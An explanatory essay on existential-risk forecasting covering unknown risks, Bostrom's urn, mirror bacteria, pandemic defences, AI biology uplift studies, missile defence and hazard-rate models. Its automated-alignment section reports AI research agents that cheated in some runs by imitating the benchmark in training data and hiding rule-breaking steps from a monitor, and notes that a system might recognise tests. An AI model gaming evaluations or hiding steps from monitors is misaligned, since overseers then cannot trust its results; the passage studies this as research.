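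In 2002, Bostrom ranked eleven routes to sudden extinction roughly by probability, though he gave no number. "Something unforeseen" came seventh, behind badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens but ahead of natural disease and asteroids. His ranking doesn't support the idea that the worst dangers are probably unknown.

In a 2018 survey of existential risk estimates, Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard found only one source, Pamlin and Armstrong, that gave a figure for unknown risks. In 2020, Aird, who maintains a database of existential risk estimates, knew of only one other, Ord's. Dickens infers that most other forecasters haven't seriously considered unknown risks.

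Leaving out unforeseen dangers causes an error only when somebody adds up the risks from named hazards and treats the sum as the whole risk. Most of the estimates described earlier, including Carlsmith's for AI and Hellman's for nuclear war, cover a single hazard, so they don't need to include unforeseen dangers. A question about extinction from any cause, like the one in the 2022 tournament, includes them without listing them.

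Ord didn't set his estimate below 1 in 30 because people 50 or 100 years ago would have found it very hard to name today's main risks, and the few who tried "didn't do that well". He told Wiblin and colleagues that he was less able to explain why it wasn't higher.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. He defines a black ball as a technology that "by default" destroys the civilisation that invents it.

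Whether a technology is a black ball therefore depends partly on the society that discovers it. In Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" example, almost anyone could make a nuclear explosive. If governments couldn't watch everybody, someone would probably use one, but a society that could stop every attempt might survive the same discovery. Bostrom therefore considers global government and much stronger policing, up to constant surveillance of everyone, as protection.

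His hypothesis also covers disasters short of extinction. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's people die, or if global output falls by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so we could not infer the probability of extinction even from a reliable probability of drawing a black ball.

In the simplest version of the model, each draw is independent of the others. If a share p of the balls are black, the chance of drawing at least one in n draws is

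P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one ball in a thousand is black, the chance of drawing at least one black ball is 9.5% after 100 draws and 63% after 1,000. With enough draws, drawing one becomes almost certain, however rare black balls are.

One critic of the hypothesis who favours rapid technological progress argues, much as Deutsch does, that the draws are not independent, because one invention can neutralise another. Cheap and effective vaccines could protect people against bioterrorism, and blast-resistant buildings could reduce the damage from easily made nuclear weapons. If people invent the defence first, the dangerous technology may never be a black ball.

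The critic also argues that it is safer for many people to invent things at once. Suppose an urn holds one black ball, its antidote and two harmless balls. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50% chance that the black ball comes out before the antidote. If they draw two at a time, the chance falls to a third, because the black ball and the antidote sometimes come out together.

Bostrom had already allowed for part of this objection. He wrote that vulnerabilities can close as well as open, and that the danger from easy nukes would end once people could affordably stop the explosions from causing unacceptable damage. So the objection defeats the formula above, but not his claim that a civilisation might not survive until a vulnerability closes.

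Two assumptions weaken the critic's argument for faster invention: that every black ball has an antidote and, in the example with four balls, that the antidote is as likely as the danger to come first. Bostrom argued in 2002 that a destructive self-replicating robot would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it. If a weapon has an 80% chance of arriving before its antidote, people drawing one ball at a time face an 80% chance of a dangerous gap, not 50%. People also have to manufacture and distribute an antidote after inventing it, while an attacker may need only one working weapon.

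### Whether new dangers only look large

New risks may look large because we don't yet have much evidence that would lower our estimates of them. If we knew nothing about the history of asteroid impacts, we might think extinction by asteroid was quite likely, but 2,000 centuries of human survival show that it isn't. We have no comparable record for advanced AI. Ord accepts that this largely explains the pattern in his estimates, and says that a little more evidence could change his figures most for the least familiar risks.

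Dickens doesn't find this a compelling reason to dismiss the new risks. He argues that most of human history is a poor guide to a civilisation with today's technology, and that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once.

Aird takes a position in between. He thinks today's high estimates may be reasonable, but that if people develop several other powerful technologies without a catastrophe, later forecasters should lower their estimates for the next one. The adjustment might be small at first. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that every such technology carries a 10% risk or that every one carries a 0.1% risk, an average of about 5%. If humanity survives five of them, her average falls only to about 3.8%. Even that reduction may be too large, because nobody would be left to make the calculation if humanity had died out.

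Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, worried that if uncertainty is a reason for concern, things nobody has thought of should concern us most, because we are most uncertain about them. Ord agreed that forecasters need some reason for concern besides uncertainty. He said he would worry far less about AI without specific arguments that intelligence gives humans their power and that AI systems could have reasons to take it from them. Nobody can give such arguments for an unknown technology, so it makes sense that he gives all unforeseen risks together a lower figure than AI.

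The existing categories may also cover most surprises. Wiblin suggested to Ord that AI covers computing, pandemics cover the life sciences and nuclear war covers physics, leaving little out. Stefan Schubert similarly argued in a comment on Dickens's essay that few risks may fall outside Ord's categories, although people could still discover new dangers within them. Dickens had tried to list every possible type of existential risk and gave up after about a dozen. One of his entries was a worldwide loss of the desire to have children, which fits none of Wiblin's three categories.

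A forecaster's risk category can include a danger that her estimate doesn't account for. In 1930, a forecaster might have estimated the risk from bombs dropped from aircraft, a category that would include nuclear weapons. But if she had based her estimate on the explosives of her day, readers could have learned almost nothing from it about nuclear war.

Ord's main reason for not going above 1 in 30 is that he sees "a decent chance" that people will start taking more care within a hundred years, which would reduce risks from every cause, including unknown ones. The response to the hole in the ozone layer offers some precedent. The philosopher John Leslie compared unknown risks to it because it was a nasty surprise that resulted from technological advances. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, two years after scientists reported the hole. But replacements were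 fairly cheap, and governments may find it harder to give up a technology with large military or commercial value.

Dickens is most persuaded by a different objection, that AI may matter more than any unknown technology. A superintelligent AI that people could trust might protect them from later dangers, while one that took control would already have deprived them of a future. In either case, later dangers would add little to the total risk of extinction this century. But the objection doesn't apply to unforeseen dangers that arrive before advanced AI.

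### Mirror life as a test case

Mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules have reversed handedness, are a recent example of a danger that most experts had overlooked. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues called the risks "unprecedented and largely overlooked" in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Some of these scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

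Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells inspect, and they didn't reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions probably could too. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

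Louis Pasteur proposed mirror-image life in the nineteenth century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* (2025). A few researchers had considered its dangers before 2024, but nobody had analysed them thoroughly. In 2019, biologists discussed mirror cells at a workshop, and one participant, John Glass, recalls in Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that everybody "thought this was cool". That year, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for work towards designing, building and safely deploying mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

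People had therefore foreseen mirror life, but most of the relevant experts had missed its danger. This supports Dickens's view that forecasters overlook serious risks, but it counts against his claim that thinking harder about possible dangers probably won't reveal the ones that depend on future technology. Aird had disagreed with that claim, noting that people had already identified the risks from AI and nanotechnology in this way. With mirror life, the search had begun by 2019, when Open Philanthropy started funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity risks, including mirror life. The warning followed five years later, when the organism was still at least a decade away.

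Mirror life is harder to place in Ord's table. A mirror bacterium would be a designed pathogen, so "engineered pandemics" seems to include it. But Ord based his 1 in 30 mainly on military programmes and groups that want to kill everyone. Mirror bacteria could escape by accident from well-meant research, and they could destroy crops and ecosystems as well as infect people. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a strategy by the research organisation RAND, treats the problem as unprecedented and says that even pandemics don't compare with it.

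A forecaster who already had a figure for unforeseen risks may have covered mirror life in it. Suppose she had given unforeseen risks 3.3% and now puts mirror life at 0.5%. If mirror life is the kind of surprise she had allowed for, she should move 0.5 percentage points to it from unforeseen risks, which leaves 2.8% for unforeseen risks and doesn't change her total. She should raise the total only if the discovery makes her think such dangers are more numerous or worse than she had assumed. A forecaster who had allowed nothing for surprises should add the full 0.5%, unless her figure for engineered pandemics already covered mirror life.

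Nobody knows whether the danger is as great as the warning suggests. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and wouldn't survive well. Participants in a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), held a range of views on the threat, and one noted a lack of significant evidence for assessing it. The best evidence would come from a mirror bacterium, but the scientists who gave the warning don't want anyone to make one. Researchers can still test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.

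If the warning about mirror life is right, it is a problem for the critic who expects every dangerous invention to have an antidote. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and viruses that would attack mirror bacteria. They judged these very unlikely to be enough, mainly because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support attempts. The best protection would then be a decision not to develop the technology, and having more people develop new technologies at once would make that decision harder to enforce.

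The response to mirror life so far partly supports Ord's hope that people will take more care. Scientists who had wanted to build mirror organisms now argue against it, well before anyone can. But governments had not yet set out policies on mirror life, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to 30 years.

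## Technologies in development that could change each of the three risks

Nobody can yet make mirror bacteria, but people have already tested other technologies that could change the risk of extinction. Knowing how each one works, how far it has come and which forecasters could have taken it into account helps show whether estimates leave out more protection or more danger.

### Dual-use technology and the offence-defence balance

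A dual-use technology can serve both protection and attack. Asteroid deflection is an extreme example. Some weapons scientists were interested in pushing dangerous asteroids off course, usually with a series of nuclear explosions near the asteroid's surface. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned that anyone able to deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also direct a harmless one at it. They thought hitting the Earth would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

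Sagan and Ostro estimated that natural impacts cause a global catastrophe about once every 500,000 years, a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. A perfect deflection system could only remove that risk, so it would make people less safe if it raised the chance of a deliberate or accidental impact by more than the same amount. They thought the risk of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than the natural risk.

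They also thought there was time to wait, because a telescope survey would probably find a threatening asteroid decades before it hit, and later technology would probably offer cheaper and safer ways to deflect it. So one of their reasons for not building the defence people could already describe was that they expected a better one to be invented. Their argument doesn't cover comets from the outer solar system, which might be detected only a few months before impact.

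The asteroid survey could also help an attacker. Of the hundred or so large asteroids known in 1994, only about one a century would pass close enough for an attacker to redirect it. With a nearly complete list of about 2,000, the wait might be only a few years.

*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, argues for much less concern, because a state able to steer an asteroid would presumably also have nuclear missiles, which are faster and far easier to aim. Ord thought a self-inflicted impact was extremely unlikely, though possibly still a bigger risk than a natural one.

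The offence-defence balance compares the effort needed to cause harm with the effort needed to prevent it. If somebody could start an outbreak for $100,000 and governments had to spend $1 billion to stop it, the balance would strongly favour the attacker. A dual-use technology can still make people safer if it helps defenders more than attackers.

### Far-UVC light

Ultraviolet light kills airborne microbes, but the usual wavelengths can harm skin and eyes, so most devices shine it inside a cabinet or near the ceiling. Far-UVC light (200 to 235 nanometres) hardly penetrates skin or eyes, so people may be able to stay in the room while the lamps are on. The lamps could weaken an outbreak before anyone identified the pathogen, and they are almost useless to an attacker.

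*The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments* (Anderson, Lott and colleagues, 2026) found strong results in laboratories but limited evidence from real buildings. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few trials with patients, which compared twelve Danish care homes over six months. One home had lamps in its common rooms, another had them in residents' rooms as well, and ten had none. The age-adjusted rate of infections that needed hospital treatment was 88% lower in the first home than in the homes without lamps. In the second home it was only 31% lower, which could be due to chance.

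It would be odd if fewer lamps protected people better. Kristensen and colleagues didn't assign the homes at random, and the home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms daily, which few of the others did. They also counted urinary infections, though lamps can't prevent infections that come from a patient's own bacteria. Their listed affiliations include the company that makes the lamps. They call their results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

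A randomised trial of the older kind of ultraviolet device found a much smaller effect. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, switched devices on and off in four Australian care homes. The devices were in shared areas, not residents' own rooms. The infection rate was about 9% lower with the devices on. This could be chance, but an analysis the researchers hadn't originally planned found a statistically significant 12% reduction over 110 weeks. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial with 848 devices in twelve nursing homes, which should provide more evidence. The trial's second winter ended in April 2026. For far-UVC, Kristensen and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial under way in care homes.

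Even excellent lamps would stop a pandemic only if people installed them in enough places. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If a share s of infections happens in rooms with lamps, and the lamps prevent a share e of those, each infected person infects on average

R = 3 × (1 − s × e)

others. The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. If half of infections happen in rooms with lamps, R can't fall below 1.5 even if the lamps are perfect. If the share is 80% and the lamps are 90% effective, R falls to 0.84. A forecaster who wants to include far-UVC light in her estimate therefore has to guess how many schools, offices and homes will install it, as well as how well it works.

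### Early detection by sequencing

Quarantine and vaccine development can't begin until somebody notices an outbreak. Most laboratory tests look for one particular pathogen. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* contrasts them with metagenomic sequencing, which lets scientists identify known pathogens in a sample and also investigate sequences they don't recognise.

Sequencing could help most against a pathogen that spreads widely before it makes people ill, because doctors might not know there was anything to test for. Researchers at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a sequencing project now called SecureBio Detection, were especially worried about a virus that behaved like HIV but spread faster.

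Tests for a specific pathogen can be slow to become available, even when people are already ill. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives the example of a new mpox strain that began spreading in an outbreak in September 2023. Scientists identified the strain in January 2024, but the first validated test for it did not appear until that August.

SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that SecureBio and its partners were collecting wastewater in twenty American cities by 30 October 2025. SecureBio (2026) reported in March that it had found measles in wastewater from an area with more than a million people and only one identified case. The network had by then detected measles 21 times, but nobody knew how many cases it had missed.

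The fastest result so far took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying health officials. SecureBio expects to reach five days, and eventually three with heavy investment. If infections double every four days, cutting the delay from seven days to three would halve the number of people infected by the time officials heard. The same improvement would hardly matter for a pathogen whose infections doubled every three months. Sampling more cities, including some outside the United States, would be more useful against that pathogen.

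AI already helps with this defence. As the network grew, its software flagged more suspicious sequences than people could check. SecureBio now gives the flagged sequences to leading AI models, which handle the clear cases and have cut the human work by about 80%.

### Faster vaccines

Makers of messenger-RNA (mRNA) vaccines can use much the same production process for each disease and change the genetic instructions. In 2020, Moderna designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome and gave it to the first volunteer about two months later. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines in December. Trials and production took most of the year, so an AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days.

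The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants a vaccine ready within 100 days of scientists identifying a new threat. Nobody has yet done this in a pandemic. Governments can also slow vaccine development. In August 2025 the US health department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. This supports Rees's view that politics may be a bigger obstacle than science.

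Ord's 1 in 30 is the pandemic estimate most likely to underweight vaccines, because he made it before the Covid vaccines existed. The tournament's forecasters had seen those vaccines by 2022. Clancy's calculations in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* imply that both the superforecasters and the biorisk experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, perhaps because of defences such as vaccines.

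### AI-assisted biology

The same advances in biology could help an attacker. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes automated laboratory work and models trained on biological data. In 2025, researchers used one such model to generate a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which pointed to a possible treatment. A model that helps scientists predict the effects of a genetic change could also help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous.

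General-purpose language models might increase the number of people able to try to cause a pandemic. Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and two universities, gave people without training in biology difficult biosecurity tasks to do on a computer. Those who could use AI did better than those limited to internet searches, and on several benchmarks they also beat trained experts.

Novices did much worse in a real laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. Among those with AI and the internet, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The trial used models from the summer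 of 2025, so newer ones might help more, and it didn't measure how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

Critics who say that estimates ignore future defences rarely quantify how much a defence would reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then gave new forecasts for thirteen scenarios about what AI could do, and for two of those scenarios with particular safeguards in place.

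| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and genetic orders | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models' files private and make the models harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Someone who held all the median views would expect these measures together to remove nearly nine tenths of the risk that AI had added.

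That is a large effect from measures people already know how to begin. However, the 0.4% estimate applies only if everyone concerned adopts them. If a forecaster gave adoption an even chance, her estimate for that scenario would be about 0.8%. Once a company has published a model's files, it can't recall them, so a late decision to keep models private would protect people less.

Most of the forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. Anyone who took the 1.5% literally should then have raised her forecast substantially.

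A second group of forecasters gave a lower number. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people some months after o3's result, and their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The event they were forecasting was slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so their figure should if anything have been higher. Some may not have known about o3. The first group may also have assumed that if AI passed the test so early, it would be much more powerful in other ways too, and the world would therefore be more dangerous. In either case, people don't necessarily revise their estimates to match earlier conditional forecasts once the condition has come true.

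The second group made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, about five times the actual share. After learning the result, 65 of the 77 answered again, and their median forecast for a serious outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

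*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a reason to treat all these figures cautiously. Experts on computer attacks have decades of incidents to study, but almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times. Forecasting events that have never happened is hard, as forecasters' opposite mistakes about the virology test and the laboratory trial show.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also very far from extinction. As a rough comparison, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for terrorism, with one attack a year and an α of 0.5, gives about a 0.32% chance per year of an attack killing more than 100,000 people. This is very close to the experts' estimate of 0.3%, but the match may be partly a coincidence, since the experts also counted accidents.

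Multiplying the whole curve by five, to match the 1.5% forecast, would raise the extinction risk from 1.4 to 7 in a million a year. Over a century that is about 0.07%, still nearly fifty times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. More frequent attacks alone would therefore not justify an estimate as high as his. AI would also have to make the worst attacks much deadlier than the historical pattern suggests.

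### Missile defence

A purely protective technology can increase the danger of nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence works only if each side believes that the other could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Missile defence can weaken that belief even if it would fail against a full-scale attack.

Suppose country A has 200 missiles, and country B has 100 interceptors that each have a 50% chance of destroying one. If A attacks first with all 200, B stops about 50 and 150 get through. But if B attacks first and destroys 160 of A's missiles on the ground, A has only 40 left to fire back. B can aim two or three interceptors at each of these, so about seven or eight get through.

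A's leaders might therefore worry that B would be tempted to strike first in a crisis, whatever B's reasons for building the defence. They could buy more missiles. If they had 400 and still lost 80% on the ground, about 35 would get through. They could also plan to launch as soon as their sensors indicated an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, partly to avoid a race between defences and the weapons built to overcome them. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including an underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to American missile defences, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

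The existing American system against long-range missiles had only 44 interceptors in 2025 and was meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. It had hit its target in little more than half of its tests. A system of that size could also save a city from a missile launched by accident. In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, later called Golden Dome, with some of its interceptors in space. It was still in development in 2026, and nobody had shown that it could stop a large attack that included decoys.

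The risk of extinction may depend more on the size of the arsenals than on how many missiles a defence stops. Ord's estimate rests partly on the possibility that arsenals will grow, and missile defence is one reason they might. Better ways to feed survivors would reduce the danger without threatening anyone's ability to retaliate. Companies already grow edible protein from bacteria that get their energy from gas instead of sunlight, but they make only a small fraction of what a country would need in a nuclear winter.

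### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Countries protect some of their missiles by hiding them on submarines or mobile trucks. Better sensors, and AI that can search their data quickly, could make these weapons easier to find. This would weaken deterrence in the same way as missile defence, because an attacker could hope to destroy more missiles before launch.

Radar satellites can see trucks carrying missile launchers at night and through cloud, but a truck can move between passes. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a satellite passes once an hour, it could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres by the next pass. If satellites pass every ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. AI can help by picking out likely launchers from far more images than people could examine. Companies already sell radar images, and the United States has been developing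 satellites to follow moving vehicles.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most light. Navies mainly listen for them, but modern missile submarines are very quiet. Underwater drones and more sensitive magnetic sensors might eventually help find them, especially if AI can combine weak signals from many of these devices. No country is publicly known to be able to track another major power's whole submarine fleet.

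These sensors can also make war less likely. Satellites that find launchers can help inspectors verify an arms-control agreement, or show leaders that a reported attack is a false alarm. Which effect is larger depends on whether a country can find its rival's weapons quickly enough to destroy nearly all of them at once. A country that can find only half gains useful information but would still face retaliation if it attacked.

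Nuclear forecasters could easily have considered these technologies. The median participant in Williams and colleagues' survey didn't change their forecast to account for detectable submarines, perhaps because they expected land-based missiles to still deter an attack or thought most of the risk came from escalation and accidents. Ord and the tournament's forecasters were also free to include better sensors and missile defences in their estimates.

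### AI systems that work on AI safety

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Until recently, people did nearly all of it, so a forecaster could ask how quickly a fairly small group of researchers would make progress. AI systems can now do some of the research.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to mitigate ten known alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). Kirchner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. For each failure, five copies of Claude read earlier research, then proposed and tested ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The copies saw their scores on several benchmarks, shared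 their findings and tried again for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each benchmark by what fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the new training closed. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. This discouraged the copies from improving one result at the expense of the others. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

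For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the copies had never seen. The gains largely held for models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who covered seven of the failures and had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

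The contest was unequal because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, and Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably included some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Even so, each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, so a company could try far more ideas this way than by paying people.

Success on these failures may not carry over to the ones that could lead to extinction, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. A dangerous system might behave well in every test because it recognised the tests, and researchers would then learn little from its score. Chen and colleagues also cite an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous on problems where people can't judge the answers well, because errors would go unnoticed.

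The experiment produced a mild version of this problem. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read each program before it ran. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. The cheating included attempts to build training data that imitated the benchmark and to hide steps that broke the rules. The true share could be higher, since a monitor built on the same model might have some of the same blind spots.

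AI systems that automate research may either increase or reduce the risk from AI, because making models more capable and making them safer require much the same skills. A system that can read papers, write training programs and learn from the results can use a benchmark for deception to make a model more honest. It could use the same procedure with a benchmark for programming or persuasion to make a model more capable. Capabilities are often easier to measure than trustworthiness, so automation might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. But if companies devoted most of their automated research to safety, they could solve problems that human researchers would not have reached in time.

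Earlier forecasters could have considered this possibility, as some teams in the 2022 tournament did. Carlsmith wrote five years before this experiment, but he could have included the possibility in his 40% estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems.

The same technology could raise some of the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain of premises and lower others. Suppose, for illustration, that automated research cuts that 40% to 20%. The total falls from about 5.1% to 2.6%, and a critic who adjusted only for better safety research would report this lower figure. If faster progress also raises the chance that powerful systems are possible by 2070 from 65% to 95%, the total becomes 3.8%. If it also leaves people less time to respond, so that the chance of a complete loss of power rises from 40% to 60%, the total becomes 5.6%.

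## Whether added protection and added danger cancel out over a century

Better sensors could prevent a nuclear war or tempt someone to start one, and automated research could make AI safer or more powerful. Nobody knows which effects will be larger over the next hundred years. Even if a forecaster thinks help and harm are equally likely, the arithmetic usually doesn't justify assuming that they cancel and carrying today's hazard rate forward to get her all-things-considered estimate.

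### Even odds don't give the middle answer

Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year today. New defences might halve that rate every 25 years, or new weapons might double it every 25 years. If the rate starts at h and doubles every d years, the total hazard after T years is

H = h × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

For a rate that halves every d years, the last bracket becomes (1 − 2^(−T/d)). The probability of extinction is 1 − exp(−H).

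| Yearly rate | Rate after 100 years | Total hazard | Probability over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.100 | 9.5% |
| Halves every 25 years | 0.006% | 0.034 | 3.3% |
| Doubles every 25 years | 1.6% | 0.541 | 42% |

A forecaster who thinks halving and doubling are equally likely should estimate the risk at about 23%, the average of the two probabilities, rather than 9.5%. If she thinks all three rows are equally likely, the average is 18%. She would have to be 84% sure of halving for the weighted average of halving and doubling to be 9.5%.

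The average is high because even perfect defences would lower her estimate by only 9.5 percentage points, while new dangers could raise it by up to 90.

The gap is much smaller if technology changes the risk slowly. If the rate halves or doubles only once in the century, the probabilities are 7.0% and 13.4%, which average 10.2%. The gap also shrinks if the risk is already very high. Starting from 1% a year, a constant rate gives 63% and the halving and doubling cases average 64%, because a probability can't rise above 100%.

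Protection and danger cancel out if both arrive in the same future at the same pace. If weapons double the rate every 25 years while defences halve it every 25 years, the rate stays at 0.1%. But a forecaster who doesn't know which will have the larger effect has to average the risk across two different futures, one in which the rate rises and one in which it falls.

The result also depends on what she means by "equally". In the table, repeatedly halving the rate removes 0.066 from the total hazard. If the bad future added 0.066 instead of repeatedly doubling the rate, its probability would be 15.3%, and the average of the good and bad futures would be 9.3%, almost the same as the constant-rate answer.

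Neither meaning of "cancel out" fits every technology. A vaccine that prevents half of deaths reduces a danger in proportion to its size, whereas a new kind of weapon adds a danger that wasn't there before. Protection against existing dangers can't remove more risk than those dangers pose, so it can't offset a much larger new one. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over a century at 0.1% from nuclear war, 0.01% from natural pandemics and about 0.01% from all other natural hazards together. On those figures, no defence invented in the 1940s could have lowered the risk by as much as nuclear weapons raised it, unless people had created some other large danger by then.

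### Reasons to expect one effect to be larger

Extinction is irreversible, so a dangerous period matters even if safety follows. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of extinction over twenty years is 18%. Making twenty years perfectly safe would remove only the roughly 2% risk that they would have had at today's rate.

Defences also have to be in place widely and in time, while a weapon may need to work only once. People may have weaker incentives to build defences, too. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, the economist and minister Andrew Leigh treats extinction risk as a balance between a stock of dangerous capability and a stock of defensive capacity. He argues that markets, left alone, will produce too much capability and too little defence. A company that builds a more capable model earns the profits, and a state that builds one may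 gain an advantage over its rivals, but the benefits of a good safeguard go largely to competitors, other countries and people not yet born, none of whom pay for it.

But protections accumulate. Sewers, disease surveillance and vaccine factories remain when the next pathogen arrives, and some of them work against pathogens nobody has seen. Leigh himself points out that early cities and factories raised death rates, but that richer societies later paid for sanitation, hospitals and safer workplaces. Dangerous knowledge accumulates too, but most people want to survive, which gives them a strong reason not to use it.

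That makes the doubling path in the table less plausible than the halving path. The yearly risk would have to rise sixteenfold without anyone stopping it, and people who noticed even part of that rise would probably make large sacrifices to reverse it, as Ord expects. A forecaster could therefore reasonably give the doubling path much less than even odds. But because the risk over the century is 42% on the doubling path and 3.3% on the halving path, the doubling path would still account for most of her average unless she thought it quite unlikely.

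Countries that all want to survive may still not work together to reduce the danger. One commenter in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they become. Each country may prefer a world without a particular weapon but still build it because a rival might.

### A model in which risk rises and then falls

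Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model what happens when people who want to survive get steadily richer. Their model has two main variables:

- A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety.
- x is the share of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection.

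The yearly hazard rate is

h = k × A^α × x^β

where k sets the overall level of danger, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. In their worked illustration α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling A then doubles the hazard if x stays the same. But if people hold their consumption where it was and put all the new capacity into safety, x halves and the hazard falls by half.

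A planner chooses x each year to maximize expected well-being, discounting the future at an ordinary rate, such as 2% a year. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future is worth less, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich, giving up a little consumption barely lowers their well-being, and the future is worth more. The planner then gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard can start to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country grows richer.

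They illustrate it with 2% growth a year, starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. They set the hazard at about 0.1% a year today, to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, and chose the other values so that it would peak in about 25 years. Both figures are assumptions, so the curve isn't evidence that the risk is 0.1% or that it will peak around 2050. With these settings, the chance that humanity never suffers a man-made existential catastrophe is about 65%.

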